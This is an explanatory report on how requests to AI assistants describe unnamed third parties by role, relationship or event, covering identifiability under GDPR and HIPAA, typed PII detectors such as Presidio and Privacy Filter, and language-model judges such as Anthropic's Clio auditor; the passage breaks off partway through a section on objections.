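# People described but not named in requests to AI assistants: detection and identification

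## How a request points to someone without a name

People who use AI assistants such as ChatGPT often write about other people, and they often leave out the names. They want help with a manager, a nurse, an ex-husband or a driver. Such a person is a *third party*: someone in the request who is neither the user nor the company that operates the assistant. Leaving out the name protects a third party less than one might expect, because a description can single out one person as well as a name can, and sometimes better (there are a lot of John Smiths). Three requests of an ordinary sort:

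- "The only nurse on the night shift gave my father the wrong dose. Help me write a complaint."
- "My manager keeps cancelling our meetings. How do I raise it with her?"
- "What could the driver who hit a cyclist outside our school on Friday be charged with?"

The reference to the nurse is a *role description*, which identifies someone by job or position. The word "only" narrows the phrase to one person, when it might otherwise fit three people on a busy ward. The reference to the driver is an *event description*, which identifies someone through something that happened. The crash happened once and one person was at the wheel, so anyone who saw it or can find the local news report can identify the driver.

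"My manager" is a *relational description*, which means that who it refers to depends on who is speaking. If ten thousand users type it, it refers to something like ten thousand managers. But a reader who knows which user typed it can identify the manager from an organisation chart, a staff page or a question to a colleague. The company that runs the assistant usually has the user's account details, and an employer that provides the assistant knows who its staff report to. So deleting every third party's name from a chat log does little to protect the managers mentioned in it if the users' names stay attached.

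Real requests mix these kinds of description. The complaint about the nurse also contains "my father", which describes a second person by relationship, and the wrong dose, an event the hospital may have on file.

### Identifiers and the candidate set

A *direct identifier* is a detail that points to one person by itself, such as a full name, an email address or a phone number. An *indirect identifier*, which statisticians also call a quasi-identifier, fits many people by itself but can single one out when combined with other details. A job, a town, an age and a date of admission are indirect identifiers.

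How far a combination of details narrows down who is meant depends on the *candidate set*, which is all the people the description could fit, given what the reader knows. Suppose that a country has 600,000 nurses, one of its towns has 1,200, the stroke ward of the town's hospital has 24, and one nurse worked there on Tuesday night. (The numbers are made up, but the proportions are plausible.) The town cuts the set by a factor of 500, the ward by a further 50 and the shift by a further 24, which leaves one person. None of these details would identify the nurse alone. Many wards have a single nurse on at night, so "the only nurse on the night shift" could fit thousands of people if the hospital is unknown.

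A rare detail rules out more people than a common one. If nine in ten nurses are women, then on a ward of 24 nurses, "she" leaves about 22 candidates and "he" leaves two or three.

This arithmetic assumes that the reader can use every detail, which is often false. For example, the reader of the complaint could be a stranger, a colleague who knows which ward the user's father is on, or an assistant that the hospital has connected to that ward's staff rota.

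| Details in the request so far | Stranger | Colleague on the ward | Assistant with the ward's rota |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a nurse" | 600,000 | 24 | 24 |
| and the town | 1,200 | 24 | 24 |
| and the stroke ward | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| and "the only nurse" on Tuesday night | 24 | 2 | 1 |

The last detail is true of only one nurse, but it doesn't help the stranger, who has no record of who worked when. The colleague remembers that one of two people usually takes Tuesdays. The assistant can find the nurse with a single query to the rota, which is why lookups in company data matter so much for descriptions of this kind. Without the rota, the assistant knows about as much as the stranger, plus whatever it can draw from the rest of the conversation.

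A description that fits two nurses also gives them little protection. If the colleague picks the wrong one, a nurse who did nothing gets blamed for the dose.

### Three questions that people confuse

Much of the disagreement about unnamed people comes from running together three questions that can have different answers.

A text can refer to a particular person without naming them. "The only nurse on the night shift" and "a man on the bus who stepped on my foot" both do this, while "Nurses are underpaid" refers to nurses in general. A name is not enough to show that a text refers to a real person, since a short story may contain many invented names.

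Almost certainly no one could identify the man on the bus. Whether someone could identify the nurse depends on the reader, as the table shows. An answer about whether a person can be identified is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a reader.

How much it matters that a description identifies someone depends on the request. The user's employer could identify "my manager" in seconds, but advice on how to bring up some cancelled meetings harms nobody. A request for the manager's home address, or for a guess at her medical history, would be much worse, even though the description would be no more identifying.

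A safeguard based only on the first question will stop people from asking about their own families, and one based only on the second will have trouble with any request from a user whose identity the operator knows. The third question is the one that users and third parties care about, and it is the hardest to turn into a rule.

### The legal tests

Data protection law mostly deals with the second question. The EU's main law on personal data is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Article 4(1), in *CHAPTER I General provisions*, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A person is identifiable if someone can identify them "directly or indirectly", by a name, a number or factors specific to, among other things, their economic, cultural or social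 identity. The test in Recital 26 considers "all the means reasonably likely to be used, such as singling out", whether by the company that holds the data or by another person. Cost, time and available technology help determine which means are reasonably likely.

The European Data Protection Board, the body of EU data protection authorities, spelled this out in July 2026. To identify a person, according to the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), is to distinguish them from others in a given context, so that it becomes possible to treat them differently. No name is necessary. The board's example is a street on camera with many people in black suits and many people walking dogs, where only one person has both the suit and the dog. That is the candidate set again, with two indirect identifiers and one person left. The guidelines, which are still a consultation version, contain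 several other points that bear on unnamed people:

- The same information can be anonymous for one organisation and personal data for another.
- The attributes that identify someone may belong to other people or objects linked to them, which seems to cover "my manager" rather neatly.
- "Means" range from simply reading a document to a web search or a complex analysis, and they include hiring somebody else to do the work.
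- Partners, friends, colleagues and neighbours can be relevant identifiers, depending on the circumstances.
- The chance of identification need not be zero for data to count as anonymous, but it must be insignificant in practice.

The EDPB also warns against relying on a reader's lack of motive, since motives change and people identify others by accident.

Not every chat about a manager is unlawful. Recital 18 exempts a person's "purely personal or household activity", so a user who complains about an ex at home is probably outside the regulation, though a user who writes about a colleague for work may not be. The exemption does not cover companies that provide the means for such activity, and an assistant's operator seems very likely to be one.

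The European test may change a little. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (press release, 21 October 2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on amendments to the EU's data rules. The Council would keep the current definition of personal data and add wording on when someone counts as identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The European Parliament had not yet agreed its own position.

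American health privacy law instead uses a list. Under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a hospital may share records freely after *de-identification*, which means removing or rewriting details so that nobody can identify the people in them. One accepted method, the "safe harbour", is to delete the eighteen kinds of identifier listed in the eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, including names, phone numbers, email addresses and most dates. The list applies to identifiers "of the individual or of relatives, employers, or household members", so it also gives some protection to a patient's daughter or boss. It includes a candidate-set rule, under which the first three digits of a postcode may stay only if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover.

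Eighteen categories cannot cover every description, so the last is a catch-all for any other unique characteristic, and the hospital must also have no "actual knowledge" that what remains could identify the patient. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) illustrates actual knowledge with cases that match the kinds of description above. One patient's record gives the occupation "former president of the State University", which is a role. In another case, a researcher could recognise a relative from the details of a series of operations. In a third, the press reported that a patient had given birth to an unusually large number of children at once. In all three cases, the hospital fails the test even after deleting every item on the list.

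All these examples concern the patient, who is the subject of the record. The nurse on the night shift has much less protection. HHS notes that hospitals have no explicit duty to remove the names of their own workforce, let alone descriptions of them. HIPAA also binds only health care providers, insurers, clearinghouses and their contractors, so it does not apply to a patient's son typing into a chatbot.

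HIPAA's alternative to the list is closer to the European approach. An expert must find that the risk of an "anticipated recipient" identifying someone is very small, given other information reasonably available to that recipient. HHS sets no minimum size for the group of people who share the same combination of details, so the number depends on who will receive the data. That seems right, given how much the three readers of the nurse complaint differ.

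### What chat logs show

It would be useful to know how often people describe others to an assistant. The evidence is suggestive but does not really measure this.

The best-known study, *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024), is already old by AI standards. It examined WildChat, a collection of one million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whose users got free access in exchange for sharing their logs. The researchers sampled 5,000 English conversations and used a commercial program to detect personally identifiable information (PII), such as names, organisations, addresses and account numbers. The program found PII in over 70% of queries, although WildChat's curators had already tried to remove it. PII appeared in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code.

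Mireshghallah and colleagues report that users gave away details "about themselves and others", but they do not count the two separately, so the 70% is a poor guide to third parties. It is inflated by names from story-writing, where no real person may be involved, and by lines of code that the program mistook for web addresses. It also misses people who are described but not named. The queries printed in the study include one from a user whose girlfriend posted a video with another boy and one from a lonely user whose parents are divorcing. Another is an associate professor's recommendation letter, which, in the lines shown, refers to the student only as "him" but gives the month and building in which they met, a course and a mark, so a classmate would need very little more information to identify him.

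The sample is also peculiar. Some people may have chosen WildChat precisely to hide what they were doing, as the researchers acknowledge.

Work from 2026 uses larger or more natural samples, but its main figures describe users' disclosures about themselves. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that participants revealed personal data in 35% of their conversations, and in 51% of those about health. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) used a language model to label 1,242,109 user messages and found personal information in 34.5%. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a classifier found explicit personal health information in 21.31% of 179,057 ChatGPT conversations. These rates are hard to compare because one counts messages, the others count conversations, and the categories differ. They also don't provide a rate for third parties. People who tell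 an assistant this much about their own health, money and relationships probably also mention a fair number of doctors, bosses and partners.

*IDP-Bench* (2026) tests how language models handle information that concerns several people at once, which researchers call interdependent privacy. It cites the case of a journalist in WildChat who pasted in WhatsApp messages containing other people's information to get help with an article. The journalist may have had every right to use the messages, but the people in them had no say in whether an AI company received a copy.

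Users do not seem to think much about this while they work. Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, watched ten computer science students summarise texts, search long documents and draft emails with a simulated ChatGPT. The researchers had planted personal details in the material and did not mention privacy. The students concentrated on the task and showed limited concern until a second session, when a panel flagged sensitive details before each message was sent. Ten students doing set tasks cannot establish much about the general public, and the study measured how users handled details supplied to them rather than how they describe people they know. The panel recognised names, email addresses, phone numbers, physical addresses, social security numbers and dates of birth, so it would not have flagged a message about the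 only nurse on the night shift.

### Four views of what a safeguard should do

One view is that a developer should run a *typed detector*, a program that marks text belonging to a fixed list of categories, and protect whatever it marks. A second is that a language model should read the whole description and decide whether someone could identify the person in it. A third is that a safeguard should judge what the request would do with the information, since mentioning a person is rarely the problem. The last is that the control should apply to the lookup, the search or data query that turns "the only nurse on the night shift" into a name.

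## The case for detecting names and fixed categories

A typed detector only marks text, and another program then deletes the marked parts, replaces them or raises an alarm. Presidio and Privacy Filter are two free detectors of this kind. Presidio is a software library that Microsoft engineers maintain and expect companies to customise. Privacy Filter is a small neural network that OpenAI (2026) first documented in April. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) described it again in August.

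The best argument for tools that detect names and fixed categories is that they do a limited but very important job efficiently and predictably. Neither tool will do much for a person described only as "the only nurse on the night shift".

### Patterns, word lists and taggers

The simplest method is to search for a pattern that describes the shape of an identifier. *Re-examination of Rule-Based Methods in Deidentification of Electronic Health Records* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2020) uses this pattern for email addresses as a starting point: a run of letters or digits, an @ sign, another run, a dot and three letters. It matches most addresses ending in .com but misses ann@clinic.uk because .uk has only two letters.

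Some identifiers have a built-in checksum. Presidio looks for card numbers of 12 to 19 digits and then applies a checksum, according to Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio*. The usual checksum for cards doubles every second digit, counting from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The total for a valid number ends in 0. A random string of digits passes one time in ten, so the test rejects about 90% of order numbers and tracking codes of the right length. Where no checksum exists, nearby words can help. For example, nine digits after "driver's licence" are probably a licence number.

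Patterns are precise but miss most identifiers. Zhao and colleagues describe a set of patterns from a 2014 contest on hospital records that had a *precision* of 97.92%, meaning that nearly everything it marked was an identifier. Its *recall*, the share of all identifiers that it found, was 1.64%. Most identifiers in hospital records are names, dates and places, which have no fixed format.

Word lists fill part of the gap. Presidio lets a company supply a "deny list" of terms to always mark and an "allow list" of terms to leave alone. A hospital could list its own staff, for example. But matching words against a list doesn't account for context. *De-identification of Patient Notes with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Dernoncourt, Lee and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of "Parkinson", which refers to a patient in "Mr. Parkinson" but to an illness in "Parkinson's disease".

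A trained program called a tagger tells those two apart. It splits a text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and labels each one. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, "Harlan Oneil is a 43 years old gentleman", the correct labels are "beginning of a name" for "Harlan", "inside a name" for "Oneil" and "beginning of an age" for "43". Every other word is labeled "outside", including "gentleman", even though it refers to Harlan Oneil.

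Privacy Filter is a tagger of this kind, with eight categories:

- names of private people, including usernames and handles
- addresses
- email addresses
- phone numbers
- web and IP addresses that identify a private person or are meant for a private audience
- dates of birth and other dates that identify a private person
- account numbers
- secrets, such as passwords and API keys

Each category has four labels, for a token that begins an identifier, continues it, ends it or is the whole of it. One more label for ordinary text brings the total to 33, and the network gives every token a score for each label.

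The program then has to turn these scores into *spans*, which are unbroken stretches of text with a category. If it picks the highest-scoring label for each token separately, the labels may not fit together. In "Ben Morgan", for example, the network might give "Ben" 0.6 for "begins a name" and 0.4 for "whole name", and give "Morgan" 0.5 for "whole name" and 0.45 for "ends a name" (these scores are invented). The program would then label "Ben" as "begins a name" and "Morgan" as "whole name", so the span that starts at "Ben" would never end.

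A decoder avoids this by scoring complete sequences. In the version that Dernoncourt and colleagues use, the score of a sequence of labels y₁ to yₙ is

score = Σ aᵢ(yᵢ) + Σ T(yᵢ₋₁, yᵢ)

where aᵢ(yᵢ) is the network's score for a label at token i, and T is a score for one label following another. Privacy Filter's decoder works in much the same way and forbids impossible transitions. If the permitted transitions all score the same, "begins" plus "ends" gets 1.05 and two separate whole names get 0.9, so the program marks "Ben Morgan" as one name. It finds the winner with the Viterbi algorithm, which moves along the text and keeps only the best route to each label, so it never has to try every possible sequence. Users can also adjust the transition scores to make the tool mark more text or less.

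### One request through the steps

A user might type, "My manager, the only woman on the board, was off sick after the March fire." This request describes a third party by relationship, role and event, and it reveals something about her health.

The patterns for phone numbers, cards and emails match nothing, because the request contains no digits and no @ sign. A word list also matches nothing unless it includes "manager". Among the taggers, Presidio's category for people covers names, and the request has none. Its date category covers "absolute or relative dates", so it will probably mark "March". Privacy Filter's date category covers only dates that identify a private person, so it probably won't mark "March". De Bourcy and colleagues found that Privacy Filter caught 89% of private dates when the words just before them explained what they were, and 22% when a date stood alone.

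| Phrase | Presidio | Privacy Filter | What a reader could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My manager" | passes | passes | Look her up, if the reader knows who the user is |
| "the only woman on the board" | passes | passes | Check the company's website, if the reader knows the company |
| "off sick" | passes | passes | Learn about her health |
| "March" | probably marked | probably passes | Narrow down which fire |
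| "fire" | passes | passes | Find the company through local news |

These results follow from the published categories, and a customised version of either tool could behave differently. With the default settings, most likely, one tool would remove the name of a month and the other would change nothing. Any colleague could still identify the manager. A stranger would have to work harder but could search for news reports, since a fire at a company large enough to have a board may well have been covered.

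### Why the descriptions pass

The most obvious cause is that the lists have no category for these phrases. Presidio's long list includes Finnish identity codes and Australian company numbers, but not jobs, relationships or events. Microsoft defines an entity as text "that can be used to directly identify an individual", which leaves out most indirect identifiers, though the list does include nationalities and place names. A longer list would fix this. NVIDIA shows how to add a Presidio category for titles to the check on what users type into an assistant, and a company could add one for job words in the same way. Privacy Filter is less flexible because changing its categories requires further training.

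A tagger that has learned from names needs more than a new category to detect descriptions like "my manager", which consist of ordinary words. Taggers have trouble even with names that look like ordinary words. *Customization scenarios for de-identification of clinical notes* reports on a tagger that found 99.1% of the identifiers in a set of hospital notes. The nine names it missed were all dictionary words, as in "saw Guy in PT". Developers could add a category and train the tagger on thousands of labelled descriptions. The labelling need not be expensive, since OpenAI used a GPT-5 model to label some of Privacy Filter's training text. But labelling descriptions consistently would be hard, because whether "the only woman on the board" identifies someone depends on who reads it.

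Typed detectors also miss descriptions for reasons that have little to do with the length of their category list. One is that they assess each span of text separately, while descriptions identify people through a combination of details. According to Microsoft, a Presidio result consists of a category, a confidence score, and start and end positions. Context can change the score, but Presidio has no step that combines "woman" with "board" and "fire".

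Privacy Filter makes more use of context. Each layer of its network draws on up to 128 tokens on either side, and its decoder scores the whole sequence. But it uses this context to locate and classify identifiers, not to work out what several harmless details reveal together. It is also worse at connecting distant parts of a text. De Bourcy and colleagues tested it on chats in which the user says early on that "marigold" will stand for an account number and gives the number much later. Recall fell as the distance between the two grew. The problem is harder when a user mentions the board in one message and the fire ten messages later, because there is no account number to find.

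Typed detectors also do not estimate how many people a description fits. Their confidence scores reflect how likely a span is to belong to its category, so "John Smith" can score as highly as a name that only one living person has. A detector with a category for board members would label "a woman on the board" and "the only woman on the board" the same way, although the first can fit more people. To estimate how many people a description fits, a program would need facts about boards, towns and workforces.

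Lastly, identifying someone from a relational description such as "my manager" requires knowing who wrote it, and the detector receives the text without the writer's identity. A longer list could make the program mark the phrase every time, but it couldn't supply that identity.

Marking the phrase every time would also be a bad idea, because people often mention managers, mothers and doctors. A detector that marked them all would no longer leave ordinary conversation unmarked, which is one of its main advantages.

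### An early attempt to add jobs

In 2014 a US research programme called i2b2 (Informatics for Integrating Biology and the Bedside) helped to run a contest in removing identifiers from 1,304 hospital records of 296 patients. *Automated systems for the de-identification of longitudinal clinical narratives* (Stubbs, Kotfila and Uzuner, 2015) reviews the results. Because each patient had several records, details that were harmless in one could identify the patient when combined with details from another. The organisers were right to worry about this, and they responded by adding more categories, including profession, to HIPAA's eighteen kinds of identifier.

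The contest mostly concerned patients, but it also gave third parties some protection because the organisers added doctors' names to the list. Zhao and colleagues report 4,797 doctors' names and 2,195 patients' names.

Professions were much rarer, with 413 mentions among the 28,867 identifiers in the data (234 in the training set and 179 in the test set). That gives a tagger few examples to learn from, considering how many jobs there are and how many ways people describe them.

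The winning system had a recall of 90.92% across all categories, counting only exact matches. Zhao and colleagues later reached 95.41% on the same data by combining learned rules with two taggers. These are good results, but they provide almost no evidence of how well the systems detect professions, which made up 1.6% of the identifiers in the test set. A system that missed every profession could still have had an overall recall of 98.4%. Recall on professions alone would be a better measure of whether a detector catches role descriptions.

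Professions did not become a universal category. Two years later, Dernoncourt and colleagues built a larger dataset from intensive-care records and included the names of wards but not professions.

Even a detector that found every profession would have left most of the problem unsolved. In the request about the fire, it would replace the word "manager" and produce something like "My PROFESSION, the only woman on the board, was off sick after the March fire." Someone who knew the board could still identify her as its only woman.

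### What typed detectors do well

A detector for names and fixed categories is worth running mainly because direct identifiers do the most damage. Anyone who gets hold of a leaked chat log can search it for a name or a phone number in seconds, without knowing anything about the people in it. To identify the manager, a reader has to know the user or the company, or search for the fire, and then start again for the next person in the log. Removing direct identifiers therefore protects third parties against the largest group of readers, even if it does nothing against their colleagues. The argument is weaker if a language model with web search can identify people from descriptions with little effort, but it still holds for readers who don't try that.

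Typed detectors also need very little computation. Privacy Filter has 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only 50 million of them for any one token. It labels a whole text in a single pass, whereas a chatbot would have to write out its answer one token at a time. It can run on a laptop or in a web browser and take in 128,000 tokens at once, so an operator could plausibly check every message. Patterns and word lists need even less computation.

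Local running is a privacy advantage in itself. As OpenAI notes, text that nobody has filtered yet can stay on the user's device. If the check requires a large model on somebody's server, then the sentence about the manager's sick leave has to go to that server before anyone decides whether it should go anywhere. (Large models can run locally too, but not on most people's laptops.)

The results are also repeatable and fairly easy to audit. The same version with the same settings should mark the same text in the same way, whereas a chatbot may answer the same question differently on different days. When Presidio marks something by mistake, an engineer can see which category was responsible and raise the confidence threshold or switch that category off. A hospital can show an inspector the list of categories and the measured recall for each. A typed detector also suits HIPAA's safe harbour,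 although the catch-all category and the "actual knowledge" rule still need human judgement.

Human review is also imperfect. Dernoncourt and colleagues cite a test in which 14 clinicians searched about 130 patient notes for identifiers, and each found between 63% and 94% of them. They also calculate that, at the rates reported for paid annotators, reading a 100-million-word hospital database once would take 5,000 hours and cost $250,000.

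Most ordinary conversation doesn't trigger the detector. "My manager keeps cancelling our meetings" contains nothing on either list, so the user gets advice about the meetings without a lecture about the manager's privacy. The detector's narrow scope causes it to miss the request about the fire, but also makes it tolerable to use.

### How accurate they are, and for whom

De Bourcy and colleagues report that Privacy Filter had a recall of 98% on a large synthetic benchmark and a precision of 94%, or 97% after they corrected mistakes in the benchmark's labels. Recall fell to 58% on short made-up examples with no words to explain what an identifier was. When an explanation came just before the identifier, recall was 86% overall but only 41% for addresses. They also warn that the tool may be more likely to miss names that are rare in its training data or follow unfamiliar conventions, which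 would leave some third parties with less protection even when a user names them.

Some scores are also misleading because of what the benchmark counts as personal. *SPY* (Savkin, Ionov and Konovalov, 2025) tested Presidio on synthetic medical consultations and legal questions. For names, Presidio had a recall of about 80% but a precision of only 17 to 18%. However, SPY counts only the writer's own details as personal, so if the writer of a legal question names somebody else and Presidio marks the name, that counts as an error. For a company that wants to protect third parties, some of these errors are correct detections.

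Privacy Filter's precision on SPY was also low without extra training, at 41%, which de Bourcy and colleagues attribute to the missing labels for other people. Precision rose to 96% after training on a tenth of SPY's training data, presumably in part because the tool learned to ignore third parties. An operator who chose the higher-scoring version could therefore protect users while exposing the people they write about.

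### What the makers leave in on purpose

Filters leave some information in deliberately. De Bourcy and colleagues trained Privacy Filter to prioritize personal identifiers, "often preserving context that is not strongly person-linked by design", and they note that some users may want a different policy. Keeping this context is reasonable, because a company that removes every job, relationship and event from its support chats will have trouble working out what its customers were complaining about. The manager's request would also become useless for almost any purpose, as details were removed, well before it became anonymous.

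The makers of both tools also acknowledge the limits. Microsoft warns that *Presidio* may not find all sensitive information and says companies should also use other protections. De Bourcy and colleagues write that Privacy Filter is "not an anonymization, compliance, or a safety guarantee", and they list treating its output as safe to release among the possible misuses. They recommend using it as one of several layers of protection, with human review for medical, legal and personnel records.

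A company that runs a detector over its chat logs and then calls them anonymous relies on a claim that the detector's makers reject. Under the European legal test, the sentence about the manager would still be personal data, at least for the user's employer.

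## The case for asking a language model who could be identified

Some people prefer to use a *language-model judge*, a language model asked to decide whether a text refers to, or could identify, a person. They argue that identification depends on what the details mean and how they combine, so a program has to read the whole text to detect it. For example, "the only woman on the board" identifies someone because of what the phrase means, which no list of categories captures.

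In *Local Language Models for Context-Aware Adaptive Anonymization of Sensitive Text*, Adeseye, Isoaho and colleagues (2026) give the example of "the only woman who is an IT manager in our department". In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out that a 30-year-old female CEO is easier to identify than a 50-year-old male one, because fewer CEOs are 30-year-old women.

Some clues also require general knowledge to interpret. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) quotes an online comment by someone who walked over to see the "left shark thing" live after some final exams. The comment doesn't name a place, but the left shark was a dancer at the 2015 Super Bowl in Glendale, so the commenter probably lived there. In *QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026), a guest asks for a juice box by the bed, a cold fridge and a list of carbohydrates in grams, which together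 suggest diabetes. Such clues can reveal just as much about a third party. For example, "My ex saw the left shark after her finals" suggests where the ex lived.

### Three designs

The simplest design is a single short prompt, such as Anthropic's *PII purifier*, which instructs the model to replace all personally identifying information with "XXX" and to copy the text word for word if there is none. In the sample conversation, a man asks a friend where she lives. The output blanks out both names and nearly all of the address but keeps the rest of the chat. The prompt also includes a warning that people may disguise identifiers by putting spaces or line breaks between the characters, which would defeat many pattern-matching rules.

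It is unclear what the purifier would do with the request about the manager who was off sick after the March fire. "Personally identifying information" could easily include "the only woman on the board", but the prompt's examples are all direct identifiers, namely names, phone numbers, and home and email addresses. A model could reasonably return the request unchanged. The sample doesn't show how to treat third parties, because both people in it are taking part in the chat. The model also has to reproduce the whole text, so it could introduce mistakes into sentences that needed no redaction.

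Staab and colleagues use two models in a loop. One guesses personal attributes of the author, and the other rewrites the text to defeat the guesses. If tᵢ is the text at round i, the steps are:

1. The guessing model reads tᵢ and produces a set of guesses Aᵢ, with its reasons.
2. If Aᵢ is empty, the loop stops.
3. Otherwise the rewriting model takes tᵢ and Aᵢ, removes or blurs the clues behind the guesses, and produces tᵢ₊₁.
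4. The loop returns to the first step, unless it has reached a fixed number of rounds.

Both models see only the current version, so the guesser is in the same position as an outsider who never saw the original.

One example from Staab and colleagues is a comment whose author was 9 when the first iPhone came out and is now 25. If a rewriter removes only "25", anyone who knows when the iPhone came out and when the comment was posted can still work out the author's age. The next round of guessing should catch this. In another example, the first round removes direct references to the author's sex and the second removes subtler wording, after which the guesser can no longer infer the author's sex with any certainty. Staab and colleagues found that repeated rewriting without the guesses removes less.

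The loop protects the writer, though. It targets eight attributes, such as the author's age, occupation and income, and "the only woman on the board" reveals little about any of them, so the phrase might well survive. If the guesser worked out the user's location from the fire, the rewriter would probably make the description of the fire vaguer, which would protect the manager by accident. A developer could instead ask for guesses about everyone in the text, but that might reduce accuracy, since Krčo and colleagues found that the loop works much better with the exact list of attributes to hide than with a generic one.

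It is also hard to tell when the loop has succeeded. Staab and colleagues describe texts about lipstick from which the rewriter had removed every mention of the writer's sex. The guesser still output "female", which was correct but based only on a stereotype. They therefore had the guesser label whether each guess was based on evidence in the text.

The third design rates a text without rewriting it. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to study how people use its assistant, Claude, without having staff read the conversations. One model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. A program groups similar summaries and discards small groups, and another model writes a description of each remaining group. Finally, an auditor, which is also a language model, rates each description from 1 to 5:

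- 1: could identify an individual or a small number of people
- 2: could identify a particular company, school or community
- 3: might narrow things down to a few thousand people
- 4: might narrow things down further for someone with the right context
- 5: contains only general information

Clio removes descriptions that score below 3. "My manager keeps cancelling our meetings" would probably score a 4, since identifying the manager takes context. That score is fine for a description of many users' conversations, but would be too generous for a chat log with the user's name attached.

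In the auditor's prompt, Anthropic asks about names and about events, dates and circumstances that someone could trace to an individual. It also asks for a justification before the rating. This is much closer to what third parties need than the purifier is. However, every example in the prompt that scores 1 or 2 contains a proper name, so none shows someone who is identifiable from a description alone. A quarrel between a named man and his named girlfriend scores 1, and a job application to a seafood restaurant in a named town scores 2. A famous missing-person case scores 5 even though the example names the missing man, presumably because the case is public. The auditor's rating therefore combines whether someone can be identified with whether it matters.

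Tamkin and colleagues tested the auditor on 1,237 descriptions. Of these, 607 were real and protected privacy, and 630 were similar but contained fictional private details that the researchers had inserted. The auditor classified 98% correctly, which implies about 25 mistakes. This was a good result for 2024. But the inserted details included names, addresses and financial information, and there is no separate figure for people described without names, so the result is weak evidence of how well the auditor detects someone identifiable from a description such as "the only woman on the board".

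They also ran the auditor on 5,000 conversations at different stages of the system. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. The scores cover private information about anyone, including small organisations, so they do not provide a rate for third parties. Because the auditor produced all three figures, anything it habitually overlooks is missing from all of them.

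Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the announcement that accompanied the paper, acknowledges that the system, now called Anthropic Insights, might not catch certain kinds of private information. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested a local copy of the system and found that auditing by a language model missed major leaks. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), however, reports that privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to re-identify users from a set of descriptions and failed. Anthropic's staff had already checked every description by hand, so this tested the model's auditing and the staff's checks together.

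### The manager's request, step by step

None of these designs starts by listing the third parties in a request. A judge that did might take five steps, each of which can go wrong. The example request is again "My manager, the only woman on the board, was off sick after the March fire."

First, the judge lists every person the text refers to. Here they are the user, the manager, the only woman on the board and, by implication, the men on the rest of the board. A model that usually looks for names may list nobody. A text can also imply someone it doesn't mention. "My father got the wrong dose on Tuesday night" doesn't mention a nurse, but staff on the ward would know who was on duty.

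Next, the judge merges mentions of the same person. Commas can show that "my manager" and "the only woman on the board" are one person, but they can also separate items in a list, so "My manager, the only woman on the board, and I were off sick" could be about two people or three. If the judge wrongly treats the manager as two people, each has fewer details and looks harder to identify. If it wrongly merges two people, it may conclude that nobody fits the description, or attribute one person's sick leave to the other.

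The judge then collects what the text reveals about each person. The manager is a woman, sits on a board, supervises the user, and was off sick after a fire in March. The fire was probably at her company, but it could have been at her house. A judge that is given one message at a time will miss details from earlier messages, as well as anything in the user's account but not in the text, such as a work email address that reveals the employer. An operator could pass the account details to the judge, which would make its answer more accurate but put more personal data in one place.

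Estimating the candidate set is the hardest step. A method called BRANCH, which *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) describes, does it with a chain of probabilities. A model picks out the details that population statistics might cover, such as "nurse", "Austin, TX" and "pregnant", puts them in order, and decides which depend on which. It then estimates each probability from what it learned in training:

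expected number of people = population × P(Austin) × P(nurse | Austin) × P(pregnant | nurse)

Dependencies between attributes can change the estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Austin has a million people, that 1% of them are nurses, and that 3% of nurses are pregnant, against 1% of the whole population. The formula gives 300 pregnant nurses. A model that ignored the connection between nursing and pregnancy would use 1% and get 100. The arithmetic is the same whether the pregnant nurse is the user or someone else the user describes.

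Population statistics help less with the manager. Suppose 30 companies with boards had a fire in March and three in ten boards have exactly one woman. About nine women would then fit the description. If only four of the fires made the news, a stranger who searched for them would expect to find about one such woman, and she might be the wrong one. A colleague wouldn't need to search, so the judge should give a separate estimate for each kind of reader.

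Finally, the judge decides whether the candidate set is too small. Clio's auditor accepts a set of a few thousand people. Krčo and colleagues count someone as re-identified if fewer than five people share the details, in line with a British standard for health data. Anthropic now argues that the acceptable size depends on how sensitive the information is, so narrowing a group to twenty people is a much smaller concern if they like swimming than if they want advice on ending a relationship. By that standard, nine candidates is probably too few when the information is about sick leave. A judge could suggest "A senior colleague was off sick after an incident at work" instead. That wording would work for some purposes, but not for a question about how the company handled the fire.

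The judge's decisions can also be too strict. If it flags every message about an identifiable person, it will flag ordinary ones such as "My manager keeps cancelling our meetings".

### Objections

The most awkward objection is that a judge on a company's servers has to receive the text it is supposed to protect. How much this matters depends on where the text was going anyway. If the user is writing to an assistant that already runs on that company's servers, the judge adds no new recipient, though it may add another stored copy. If a hospital wants to check text before it leaves the building, sending it to a hosted judge defeats the purpose. Removing direct identifiers first helps with some texts, but the manager's request has none to remove, so the hosted judge would receive all of it.

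The usual reply is to run a small model locally. Adeseye and colleagues ran models with 3 and 4 billion parameters on transcripts of workplace interviews, offline on a computer with 32 GB of memory. The models looked for sensitive details and sorted them into direct identifiers, strong indirect ones such as roles in small groups, and weak indirect ones such as age. Then they replaced, reworded, generalised or deleted each detail according to its risk. Both models wrongly flagged more details than human reviewers did. Adeseye and colleagues also counted details per transcript, without separating those about the people interviewed from those about anybody they mentioned.

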